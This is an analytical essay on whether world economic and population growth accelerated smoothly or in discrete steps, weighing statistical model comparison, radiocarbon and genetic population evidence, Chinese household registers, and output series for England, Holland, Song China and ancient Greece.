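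In a rough calculation from Hanson's figures, his step model (the CES model) seems to score much better than a hyperbola, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, adds a penalty of about 4 points per parameter when there are 54 observations. The CES model has five or six more parameters than a hyperbola, so its penalty is 20 to 24 points larger. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.7% improves the score by about 190 points.

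But the score assumes independent errors, and Hanson says his main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Several of the 54 figures are also interpolations. The hyperbola is also a weak comparison because it allows no random events, so a single epidemic makes its values wrong at every later date. Roodman's version avoids this problem by including random shocks.

A fairer comparison would give the step model the same kind of random shocks as the other model. Both models would generate possible true histories, and a separate error model would add measurement error that is typically larger for early dates and persists from one date to the next. A model's likelihood is the probability of the published figures given its parameter values, averaged over the true histories it could generate. The comparison would leave out interpolated figures.

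One way to penalise complexity is to average the likelihood over every plausible set of parameter values, instead of using only the best one. This penalises a step model for each break date it could have chosen, which deals with Christiano's worry about boundaries drawn after seeing the data. Each model would also have to predict periods left out of the fitting. If one model gives the actual outcome half the probability that its rival does at each of five dates, the evidence favours the rival by 32 to 1.

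Nobody in the debate did this. Hanson compared average errors, Garfinkel compared squared errors, and Roodman tested his curve against constant growth but not against steps. Christiano predicted that Roodman's model would beat a series of exponentials on Chinese population data once both included measurement noise, but reported no calculation. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots doubling time against output and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, but calls this check very crude and offers no considered view.

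In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) used better data to formally compare two models of productivity, one in which it grows by a constant percentage and one in which it grows by a constant amount. Their Bayesian estimates favoured constant amounts even with a low prior for that model, and the constant-amount model also gave useful long-term forecasts. A similar test of world output would probably depend heavily on the figures since 1500, because earlier ones are too uncertain to favour either model by much.

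### If the smooth curve is wrong

A history of step changes doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely. Roodman points out that if Hanson's pattern kept repeating, the mode after next could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Suppose the industrial mode lasts nine doublings of 6.3 years each, or 57 years in total, and every later mode also lasts nine doublings but grows 150 times faster than the one before. All the later modes together would take less than five months, and output would again become infinite at a definite date. On average, the growth rate in Hanson's CES model rises with output about as fast as it would on a smooth curve with a B of 0.9.

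Holden Karnofsky uses the smooth curve in a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he writes that if better data ruled out the curve, he would need a new extrapolation, and he thinks a good one would still show a substantial chance of explosive growth this century. The main attempt he knows of is Hanson's, which he calls a reasonable best guess, although he sees no strong reason why the timing or speed of growth modes should follow a pattern.

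Karnofsky's other arguments would change less. Standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, whatever happened in the past, but he would trust that prediction somewhat less without history to support it. He also rejects the claim that predictions of transformative AI, by breaking with constant growth, need exceptionally strong evidence, since growth has already changed greatly, whether gradually or in steps. He allows that the true record may contain both kinds of change.

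His replacement forecast still depends on transitions recurring. Garfinkel's single transition provides only one example of a speed-up, and if growth before it was irregular, there is no earlier growth mode whose length could help estimate when the next transition will come.

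## Archaeological and regional population evidence

Most world population figures before 1700 are too rough to show whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps. Radiocarbon dates of charcoal, bones, seeds and other remains provide separate evidence. If larger populations leave more remains, the number of dated samples from each century should show how a region's population changed. The method gives only relative population sizes, but these are enough to calculate growth rates.

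### From dated samples to a population curve

Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. It then decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate a sample's age from the amount left. Because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, archaeologists compare this estimate with a calibration curve built from tree rings and other material of known age. This gives each sample a range of possible calendar dates, with a probability for each. Archaeologists add up these probabilities for all the samples in a region and treat the height of the resulting summed probability distribution as a measure of relative population.

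Researchers usually thin out the dates first, so that one heavily excavated site doesn't dominate. For Atlantic Iberia, *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses* started with 371 dates and kept 284, at most one for each 30-year phase of a site. For the central Andes, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (2025) grouped each site's dates with a cutoff of 200 years. According to the Andean paper, grouping may undercount large or urban sites, so it could hide growth where people moved into towns.

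Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the resulting curve roughly followed exponential growth, with many bumps. To test whether the bumps were real, they assumed steady exponential growth and drew random calendar dates from it. They worked out what a laboratory would have measured for each date, added typical measurement errors, then calibrated and summed the results. Repeating this 1,000 times showed how bumpy a curve steady growth could produce. The real curve was bumpier, so they rejected steady growth. But some of its tallest spikes fell where the simulated curves also varied widely, so these probably came from calibration.

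Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, call summed distributions "not statistically valid" because the method calibrates each sample independently. In one of their simulations, all the activity took place between 2,100 and 2,050 years ago. The summed curve spread it over about 150 years and added separate peaks near 2,300 and 1,950 years ago. They accept that a simulation test like the one for Wyoming and Colorado can reject a growth model as a whole, but not that it can reliably identify the centuries in which population departed from the model.

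Their own method estimates how often samples occur and finds the dates when that rate changes abruptly. It holds the rate constant between those dates, so each change represents a jump in population size rather than growth rate. Steady growth would therefore appear as a series of steps. This makes the method better suited to finding crashes and sudden arrivals than to testing for acceleration.

These criticisms matter less for growth averaged over several thousand years. Dating samples 200 years too early or too late can create a false boom within a century, but it hardly changes a 7,000-year trend.

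### Errors that look like growth

Older remains have had more time to rot, wash away or erode, so fewer of them survive. Zahid and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that Todd Surovell and colleagues published in 2009. It makes the surviving share of remains proportional to (age + 2,176)^−1.39, with age in years before 1950. If population never changed, the number of dates would still appear to grow towards the present, at this rate:

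false growth per year = 1.39 ÷ (age + 2,176)

| Age of remains, years | False growth per year |
|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.010% |
| 6,000 | 0.017% |
| 4,000 | 0.023% |
| 2,000 | 0.033% |
| 1,000 | 0.044% |

Uncorrected loss creates false growth at a rate that rises over time, so it also looks like an acceleration. In Wyoming and Colorado, correcting for loss lowers estimated growth from 0.053% to 0.041% a year. The right correction depends on the type of site. The Iberian study applied Surovell's formula only to open-air sites and treated the others separately.

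Archaeologists' choices about which samples to date also introduce errors. Heaton and colleagues point out that archaeologists who want to know when a culture began or ended may date its oldest and youngest remains, which creates false surges in population at the start and end of the culture. A single well-funded project can dominate a regional database. From about 800 to 400 BCE, the calibration curve is so flat that radiocarbon can't date samples precisely, so archaeologists may not submit them. The resulting gap could look like a population crash followed by a boom.

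A change in how people live can have the same effect. *Culture process and the interpretation of radiocarbon data* argues that dates measure a society's energy use, which depends only partly on population. People who settle down might burn more fuel and build more than people who move around. If remains per person rose by 50% over 500 years, the increase would add 0.08 percentage points a year to apparent growth, twice the long-run growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado. The paper also notes that energy use often grows more slowly than population, which would make the dates understate growth. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the society.

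### Farmers, foragers and the timing of surges

The growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado is surprising because the people there were foragers. Zahid and colleagues compared it with rates from other radiocarbon studies and found that European societies that farmed or were adopting farming grew about as fast. They concluded that farming did not raise long-run growth, and that something common to all humans, such as global climate or biology, kept it near 0.04% a year. Bettinger (2016) welcomed the result in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*.

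If they are right, the move to farming did not produce the lasting increase in growth rate that Hanson's model needs. But they chose the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago because growth looked exponential then, and they left the following 3,000 years, when the curve levels off and declines, out of the fit. They also cite a matching growth rate of 0.043% from HYDE's world totals as independent confirmation. HYDE doesn't use radiocarbon dates, but its early totals largely repeat McEvedy and Jones's guesses, so the match adds little evidence.

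They calculate that, with the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 births produce 0.08%. Tiny changes in births or deaths could therefore double the growth rate. An average that stays near 0.04% for thousands of years suggests that something pushed births and deaths back into balance, as Malthusian crowding would.

Cemeteries give some support to the view that farming sped up population growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, measured the share of young people among the skeletons in European cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. It rose after farming arrived and was correlated with the radiocarbon curve, which makes it less likely that the European surges are only artefacts of dating. However, Zahid and colleagues note that such skeletons reveal birth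 rates but not death rates, so they can't establish how fast the population grew. A short surge after farming is also compatible with an unchanged average growth rate over several thousand years.

*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (Fajardo, Riris and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger change in growth in Colombia. The study fitted two exponential growth rates to 2,083 dates and estimated when the first gave way to the second. Growth rose from about 0.008% to 0.10% a year around 3,575 years ago, an increase by a factor of about 13 (95% range 8 to 22).

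The date of the break is less certain than it looks. The model's prior placed the break about 3,500 years ago, with a standard deviation of 200 years, and the final range of 3,811 to 3,329 years ago lies inside the prior range. The model also allows exactly one break, so it would probably show a rise in growth at the break even if growth had accelerated smoothly.

Loss of older material can't explain the whole rise. If Surovell's formula held in Colombia, this loss would account for 0.014 percentage points of annual growth before the break and 0.035 points after it. Subtracting these from the estimates leaves a slight decline before the break and growth of nearly 0.07% a year after it.

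But Fajardo and colleagues doubt that the rise simply reflects population growth. In the settlement evidence, the largest increases in resident population come much later, about 2,000 years ago in one region and 1,000 years ago in several others. They suggest that people became better connected or used each site more intensively. Longer stays would also leave remains that are easier to find, although most of the sites that contributed to the rise did not become large, lasting settlements.

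The next table lists the main changes in five regions. Years ago are counted back from 1950.

| Region | Dates used | Main changes, years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Colorado | 7,900 | steady growth 13,000 to 6,000, then levelling off and decline to 3,000 |
| Central Mediterranean | 5,263 | growth from 8,100, peak at 7,500, decline to 6,450, new growth from 4,200 to 3,400 |
| Eastern North America | over 3,500 | near doubling around 6,900, rapid growth until 5,200 |
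| Southern Scandinavia | not stated | growth from 4,350, boom 4,100 to 3,850, then decline |
| Colombia | 2,083 | faster growth from 3,575 |

The Mediterranean dates come from *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* and the Scandinavian ones from *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B*. The population surges don't coincide well across regions. Population in eastern North America was nearly doubling while it declined in the central Mediterranean, and Scandinavia's grew rapidly while that of Wyoming and Colorado stagnated or shrank. Three regions grew at some point between about 4,300 and 3,400 years ago, but with several surges spread over thousands of years, some overlap is likely by chance.

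The surges don't share an obvious trigger either. In Kyushu, Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found that growth changed about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming. In eastern North America, people domesticated plants about 5,000 years ago, after rapid growth had ended, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). The underlying paper, *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, treats population growth as a cause of domestication. In Colombia, people were managing plants some 8,000 years before the break.

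These surges are so scattered that they would partly average out in a world total, as in the earlier example of ten regions taking off one after another. They are therefore weak evidence for a worldwide step.

### Genetic estimates

Geneticists use the diversity of living people's DNA to estimate the "effective" size of past populations, which can differ greatly from a head count. Effective size is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of leaving children, that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. If 1,000 women had children with only 100 men, the standard formula would give an effective size of 364, even though 1,100 people became parents.

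An apparent change in population size in genetic data can come from a change in marriage patterns or in contact between groups. Zahid and colleagues say that estimates of growth from genetic diversity depend on several uncertain assumptions and have given contradictory results about farming. Some studies find rapid expansion after farming began, while others find that the main expansions came earlier. Until researchers resolve that disagreement, they can't use genetic evidence to settle whether growth accelerated.

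### China's population registers

Radiocarbon data are least useful for the period that matters most in the debate about the year 1. According to the Mediterranean study, its radiocarbon curve becomes harder to interpret after about 2,650 years ago, because archaeologists use radiocarbon dating less systematically for later periods. For the past two millennia, China has the longest series of official population counts. In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano calls this series the only dataset in Garfinkel's essay that he would expect to provide evidence on its own.

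Chinese governments registered households because they wanted taxes and labour. The resulting records are better evidence of population than a guess about how many people the land could feed, because officials recorded people directly. They also cover a large share of humanity. But they include only the people the state managed to register, and that number could change much faster than the population.

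The registers show about 53 million people in 755 and 17 million in 760. Many people died in the rebellion that began in 755, but most of the fall reflects the government's loss of control over its provinces and registers. Part of any later recovery in the registers would likewise reflect restored control rather than population growth.

Changes in what officials counted cause other problems. In about 1110, they recorded 20.9 million households but only 46.7 million people. That is 2.2 people per household, too few for real families, and historians generally think the count left out most women and many others. They instead multiply the number of households by an assumed family size. An assumed size of five gives a population of 104 million.

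Another change in the records came just before the best-documented period of growth. Until 1740, the Qing government reported tax units, which no longer matched the number of people. It reported fewer than 30 million units in the 1730s, then 143 million people in 1741. Joining the two series would show about a fivefold increase in less than a decade. Historians avoid that mistake, but they still have to estimate the population in 1700 from indirect evidence.

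Whether the series shows acceleration before 1700 depends on which dates a forecaster compares. The registers list 59.6 million people in 2 CE and 60.5 million in 1393, which suggests almost no growth in fourteen centuries. But the later count followed the Mongol conquest, epidemics and civil war, and probably missed many people. Comparing more prosperous times suggests that growth accelerated. If the population was 104 million in 1110 and 150 million in 1600, a common estimate, growth rose from 0.051% a year before 1110 to 0.074% a year afterward.

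That acceleration depends on the assumed family size. With 5.5 people per household instead of 5, the estimated population in 1110 is 115 million, and growth slows from 0.059% to 0.055% a year. The borders also moved between these dates, so the figures don't cover exactly the same territory.

Even perfect figures would be a weak test, because China's population grew too little before 1600. If China's growth depended on the size of its own population, with Roodman's B of 0.55, growth of 0.051% before 1110 would be followed by growth of about 0.065%. That difference is far too small to detect amid the effects of wars and epidemics. The series doesn't show a clear acceleration before 1700, but it doesn't rule out the slow one that a smooth curve predicts.

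### How far the regional evidence can decide

Garfinkel reads the regional evidence as "at least weakly in tension" with a smooth acceleration. Most of the radiocarbon graphs he looked at have large, short growth spikes, often followed by flat or falling population. Growth averaged over the few thousand years around a spike was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500, but under a smooth acceleration, growth should have been faster in the later period.

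He acknowledges that he relied on published graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis of the radiocarbon data. He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance that these data are almost useless for choosing between the two histories.

Christiano trusts the radiocarbon data even less, because the populations were changing how they lived and what they left behind. But he argues that even if the data were accurate, isolated surges wouldn't count against continuous acceleration, because his simulated histories without any break looked similar. He thinks the Chinese series is also compatible with a smooth trend.

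Both histories allow for temporary booms, so the spikes alone don't distinguish them. They differ in how average growth should change over thousands of years. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55, running from Kremer's 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to his 170 million in the year 1, has average growth of 0.021% a year in the first 5,000 years and 0.054% in the next 5,000.

In the Wyoming and Colorado record, population stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the trend about 90% of the time, which corresponds to random noise of roughly 25%. At that noise level, the earlier formula gives a standard deviation of 0.012 percentage points for the difference between two 5,000-year growth rates. The predicted difference is 0.033 points, so a single unbiased record covering the whole period could probably distinguish the curve from constant growth.

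Bias makes that test much weaker. Uncorrected loss of old material would add 0.010 points to the difference, and a doubling of remains per person in the second half would add another 0.014. Together, these two biases could produce almost three-quarters of the predicted acceleration in a region whose growth never changed.

The curve is even harder to distinguish from a single jump. If growth jumped from 0.021% to 0.054% a year in 5000 BCE and stayed there, it would produce the same two averages. To tell them apart, a forecaster would have to look for further acceleration after 5000 BCE. The curve predicts growth of 0.036% a year from 5000 to 2500 BCE and 0.073% from then to the year 1, a difference of only about 1.5 times the noise in one region's record.

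Combining data from four independent regions would halve the noise, which might be enough if each region followed the world trend, but it wouldn't remove biases that the regions share. In many regions, people settled down and changed what they left behind during those same millennia. The regional evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer either history, but it does show that population could grow quickly for centuries without starting a lasting acceleration.

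## Growth that faded and growth that lasted in pre-industrial economies

Radiocarbon records can show that a population boomed, but not whether people grew richer or why the boom ended, which written records sometimes show. The sociologist Jack Goldstone called such a boom an "efflorescence", which he defined as the opposite of a crisis. De Long's *Malthusian History Not Static* quotes his definition of it as "a relatively sharp, often unexpected upturn" that usually comes with political expansion, new institutions and a flourishing culture.

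In Goldstone's account, an efflorescence includes both Smithian growth, which comes from larger markets and a finer division of labour, and Schumpeterian growth, which comes from innovation. His examples are medieval northwestern Europe, Golden Age Holland, Qing China at its height, and eighteenth-century England. Such booms often set patterns that lasted for generations but then became rigid. Innovation slowed, elites defended the existing order, and population again put pressure on land.

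England's place on this list is surprising because its growth lasted. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that Western economies stood out after 1800 because they combined three things, not because they grew. These were engines powered by fossil fuels, empirical science applied to practical problems, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs broadly educated in mechanics and experiment. He thinks this combination arose only in Britain and was unlikely to arise anywhere else. If he is right, booms were common but self-sustaining growth began only once, and England's earlier growth might have faded like the other booms without the engines.

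### How a boom can last for centuries and still fade

De Long explains efflorescences with a Malthusian model in which income per person depends mainly on the subsistence level, at which population holds steady, and the share of output spent on luxuries. If an elite takes half of output, average output per person must be twice the subsistence level. A growing taste for luxuries therefore raises income, while peace raises population by encouraging people to save and invest. Each change moves the economy to a new level, where growth stops. An observer who sees only the transition could mistake it for a lasting rise in the growth rate.

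The move back can be just as slow. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated a Malthusian model of England from 1250 to 1870. In their model, steady productivity growth raises wages until population growth offsets it:

long-run log wage = productivity growth ÷ (α × γ) + constant

α measures the importance of land in production, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With α at 0.49 and γ at 0.09, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages.

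If productivity growth then stops, a larger population slowly removes the gain in wages, so a golden age could last for generations after the growth behind it had ended. When the model lets the number of working days vary, half of the gain (in logarithms) remains after 116 years, so wages that had doubled would still be 41% above their old level. When working days are fixed, it takes 354 years for half of the gain to disappear.

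### Song China, Holland and classical Greece

The Song dynasty took power in China in 960. Officials registered 6.2 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101, which implies growth of 0.86% a year. This rate is probably too high, because the dynasty had only just reunited most of the country by 980 and its early registers are likely to have missed many households. The count of 20.9 million in about 1110 would require growth of 2% a year since 1101, so the registers' coverage was probably still changing.

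Reconstructed national accounts for China put output per person higher under the Northern Song, which lasted until 1127, than under the later Ming and Qing dynasties. By 1300, China had fallen behind Italy. The accounts cover only those three dynasties, so they can't date the decline precisely. The Song lost northern China to Jurchen armies in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols by 1279.

Holland has much better data. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, use annual estimates in which Dutch output per person grew by 0.42% a year from 1500 to 1550 and 0.78% a year from 1550 to 1600, or about 80% over the century. The early figures cover the province of Holland, the richest part of the country. Between 1600 and 1650, output per person rose by an average of 11.9% in years of growth and fell by an average of 10.1% in years of decline. Some of those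 swings may be errors in the estimates.

After the Dutch boom, Holland kept most of the one-off rise in output per person but lost its higher growth rate. Output per person stagnated from 1600 to 1650, fell by about 22% over the next fifty years, and in 1800 was still about 3% below its 1650 level. Productivity began to fall earlier, after growing by 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620. It fell sharply until 1665 and then hardly grew. Wars with England and France, and foreign restrictions on Dutch trade, added to the difficulties.

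Ancient Greece's population can only be guessed at roughly. De Long puts the number of people who called themselves Hellenes at perhaps 300,000 in 800 BCE and perhaps 4 million in 300 BCE, an increase of 0.52% a year. Even if these figures are far off, the estimated growth rate remains high because the error is spread over 500 years. If the starting population was 600,000, the rate was still 0.38%, about nine times the world average in the usual series. But the figures include anyone who identified as Greek, so they also rise when others adopt Greek culture. Houses became much larger and adults lived longer, which suggests that income per person rose too, though nobody has an output series to confirm it.

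The end of the Greek boom is hard to date. Macedon defeated the leading city-states in 338 BCE, and Rome controlled Greece by 146 BCE, but Greek settlement and science kept spreading in the meantime. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that predicted the positions of the Sun and Moon, was built between 150 and 70 BCE. The skill needed to build it was later lost, and devices of similar complexity did not appear again until the 1300s.

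### England's output since 1270

Economic historians have extended annual output estimates for several European countries back to the thirteenth or fourteenth century. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) used new annual data to study growth before industrialisation. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published estimates in 2015 that add up agriculture, industry and services, covering England from 1270 to 1700 and Britain after that. The table shows the average growth rates that Broadberry and Wallis derived from these estimates, with Dutch figures for comparison.

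| Period | Britain, total output, % a year | Britain, output per person, % a year | Netherlands, output per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1348 | 0.16 | 0.04 | none |
| 1348–1400 | −0.97 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1400–1450 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1450–1500 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1500–1550 | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| 1550–1600 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1600–1650 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| 1650–1700 | 1.02 | 1.07 | −0.49 |
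| 1700–1750 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1750–1800 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 1800–1870 | 2.07 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

English output per person roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700, but almost all of the increase came in two bursts. It rose by about 40% in the half-century after the Black Death, when total output fell and far fewer people shared the land. It then fell by about 16% over the next 250 years, before rising by about 70% between 1650 and 1700.

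That second burst looks larger because it is measured from 1650, a poor year at the end of a decade of civil war. Output per person grew by an average of only 0.38% a year over the whole seventeenth century. Population also shrank slightly after 1650, so historians don't usually count those decades as modern growth.

The date of the takeoff therefore depends on the measure of output. Output per person first grew quickly after 1650. Total output had its clearest acceleration after 1750, and more than half of its growth from 1800 to 1870 came from population growth. For a forecast of gross world product, the relevant measure is total output, which supports the later date.

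### How revised data changed the break

Older estimates made the Industrial Revolution look more sudden than later ones did. In the standard account of the 1960s, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, British output grew by about 3% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimate to about 2%, largely because the older figures gave too much weight to cotton and other fast-growing industries.

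The revision to slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also implies that Britain was richer before it began than previously thought, so more of the growth must have happened earlier. Suppose output in 1831 was 100. Growth of 3% a year since 1801 would mean it started at 41, while growth of 2% would mean it started at 55. Crafts also found that productivity explained little of the acceleration. Between 1760–1780 and 1831–1873, output growth rose from 0.60% to 2.40% a year, but productivity growth rose only from 0.05% to 0.35%. More labour, capital and education accounted for the rest.

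Bouscasse and colleagues tried to date the start of productivity growth using wages and population instead of output estimates, because wages and population are among the best-measured series for those centuries. From 1300 to 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had not improved, since otherwise the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together.

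In the simplest version of the method, the calculation is:

log productivity = log wage + α × log labour + constant

They estimated α by comparing 1340 with 1360, assuming that the Black Death caused most of the change between those dates. The estimate was 0.70, which means that a 10% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 7 to 8%. They then searched for a break in productivity growth at any date from 1550 to 1800.

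The most likely date was 1600, but the data leave a lot of room. The estimated probability of a break before 1640 is 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%. They fixed a second break at 1810 in advance, because of the Industrial Revolution, so the model can't confirm that date. It can only estimate how much growth changed there, and the answer depends heavily on what else the model contains:

| What the model includes | Productivity growth per decade after 1600 (95% range) | Productivity growth per decade after 1810 (95% range) |
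|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Capital as well | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Capital, and a falling role for land after 1760 | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The last row is their preferred estimate. Land mattered less as coal use in England and Wales rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850, while energy from all other sources rose by about 70%. Population growth therefore pushed wages down less than before, so the model needs less productivity growth to explain why wages rose.

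The growth estimates also changed between versions, although the starting date stayed at 1600. In the first abstract, as quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), productivity grew by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and then accelerated rapidly. In the draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), it grew by 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. In the version that Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, growth after 1600 is 2% a decade, half the rate in the first abstract.

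Other estimates differ much more. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it roughly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error that created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550 in the best-known version of Clark's series. Differences in method explain much of the rest.

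Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600. But they calculate that Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is within the margin of error of their English estimate. The English data are therefore consistent with both complete stagnation and the very slow growth that smooth acceleration predicts.

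The acceleration in total output also remains after the revisions, but its explanation changes. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether the shift from land to coal counts as higher productivity or as a change in how the economy worked depends on how detailed the model is. A forecaster who counts accelerations in output would include this one under either interpretation.

### Less shrinking

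Lasting growth might also come from avoiding losses. Broadberry and Wallis split average growth into good years and bad years:

average growth = share of growing years × average gain + share of shrinking years × average loss

From 1700 to 1750, British output per person grew in half of all years, by 4.76% on average, and shrank in the other half, by 4.31% on average. From 1800 to 1870, it grew in 61% of years, by 3.00% on average, and shrank in 39%, by 2.73% on average. Average annual growth was higher in the later period because years of decline subtracted only 1.05 percentage points from it, down from 2.15, while the contribution from years of growth fell by less, from 2.38 points to 1.85.

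Runs of bad years show a similar pattern. Between 1348 and 1870, Britain had 35 runs of at least three consecutive years of growth and the Netherlands had 34, about as many as Spain (34) and fewer than Italy (40). But Britain had only 19 runs of decline of that length and the Netherlands only 17, compared with 25 in Spain and 29 in Italy.

Broadberry and Wallis considered whether Britain became more stable because farming, with its bad harvests, made up less of the economy. Farming's share of output fell from over 45% in 1381 to about 22% in 1841. If each sector had grown at its 1270–1348 rate, that shift would have raised total growth only from 0.16% to 0.19% a year.

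They prefer an institutional explanation. In societies where the law treats powerful people differently, business agreements depend on who holds power. When power shifts, agreements break down and trade shrinks. Rules that apply equally to everyone let agreements survive shifts in power. This is plausible, but they don't measure how equally the rules applied at different dates, so it remains a theory. The published version, *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (2025), keeps the main finding but replaces warfare with stabilisation policy in the 2017 version's list of more immediate causes.

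The arithmetic doesn't rule out an important role for faster underlying growth. Suppose annual swings became smaller after 1750, cutting both the gains from good years and the losses from bad years by about 0.8 points. Suppose underlying growth also rose by about 0.6 points, half of which appeared as larger gains and half as smaller losses. Gains would then fall by 0.5 points and losses by 1.1, which matches the British figures.

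Errors in single years' figures can also look like real swings. If annual estimates became more accurate over time, the average measured growth rate in growing years and the average measured rate of decline in shrinking years would both fall, even if the economy had become no more stable.

### What someone living through a boom could have known

Modern estimates show that output per person grew by 0.23% a year in Britain and 0.22% in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1750. Nobody in 1750 had annual output figures, but even with these estimates, an observer would have had no reason, based on growth rates alone, to expect the two countries' futures to differ.

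The Londoner would also have had trouble telling whether British growth was more than luck. Output per person typically moved by at least 4.5% from year to year. If each year's change was independent and permanent, the average growth rate over fifty years has a standard error of about 0.64 percentage points, almost three times the growth rate itself. If every swing quickly reversed, the standard error is only about 0.09 points. So the Londoner would have had to know which gains were permanent before using the figures to judge whether growth would last.

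Wages were misleading too. English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because population grew so fast, even though productivity was growing. Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, during this stagnation. The essay described how earlier booms had ended, but England was already escaping that pattern.

One proposed marker of lasting growth is that income per person and population rise together, since in a Malthusian economy one eventually limits the other. But both also rose together in Holland in the sixteenth century, and probably for much longer in Greece, and growth in neither place lasted. England did not meet the criterion between 1650 and 1700, when its population shrank slightly, and began to meet it only after 1700. Malthusian pressure works so slowly that income and population can rise together for a century or more before one limits the other.

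Continuing invention is no better as an early sign of lasting growth, because growth depends on whether invention will keep going, and nobody can observe that in advance. Dutch productivity grew by 0.64% a year for eighty years, about three times the preferred estimate for England after 1600. Ironworkers in Song China smelted iron with coke seven hundred years before Abraham Darby did in England, and Greek craftsmen were still making new kinds of machines long after the city-states had lost their independence.

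Growth across many sectors is a stricter test. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) says that modern growth required innovation in energy, materials, transport, industrial processes and the organisation of production and government, as happened in Britain between 1700 and 1900. A few booming products such as cotton and iron would not have been enough.

British sector figures show why growth in total output isn't enough to tell growth that lasted from growth that faded. From 1550 to 1600, output grew by 0.66% a year in agriculture, 0.75% in industry and 0.54% in services, but population grew almost as fast, so output per person hardly changed. From 1800 to 1870, the rates were 0.92%, 2.67% and 2.17%, while population grew by about 1.3% a year. Output per person therefore rose substantially in industry and services but fell in agriculture, so a test requiring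 it to rise in every sector would have missed the takeoff.

Productivity per worker gives an earlier signal. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found that it began rising around 1600 in agriculture, industry and services, while the share of workers in farming began a long fall. This fits the break that Bouscasse and colleagues found, but it is not fully independent support because the sector estimates use the output series by Broadberry and colleagues.

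Between 1500 and 1650, the Netherlands had three periods of at least three consecutive years of decline, while Britain had seven. An observer in 1650 who took fewer downturns as a sign of lasting growth would have wrongly expected Dutch growth to last and British growth to fail.

Goldstone's engines fit the English case best, but he identified them by looking back at the only boom that lasted. England was unusual in many other ways, and with a single success there is no way to test which of them mattered. Coal use alone would have been a doubtful sign of lasting growth, because coal already provided half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, mostly as heat, more than a century before steam power transformed the economy.

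World figures would have helped even less. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano points out that world growth can appear to jump when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to affect the total. If a country produces 3% of world output, raising its growth rate by one percentage point adds only 0.03 points to world growth. A lasting boom could therefore run for generations before anyone could detect it in world data.

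### How survival changes the odds

A boom's survival is some evidence that it will last, because most booms that are going to fade will have done so within a few centuries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one boom in ten lasts indefinitely and the others last 100 years on average. Suppose also that a boom that will fade has the same chance of ending each year, however long it has already run.

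After 150 years, about 22% of the booms that are bound to fade are still running. Out of 100 booms, that leaves 20 of the original 90, plus the 10 that last. The chance that a surviving boom is one of the lasting ones is therefore 10 in 30, or 33%. In general:

chance of lasting = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−years ÷ 100))

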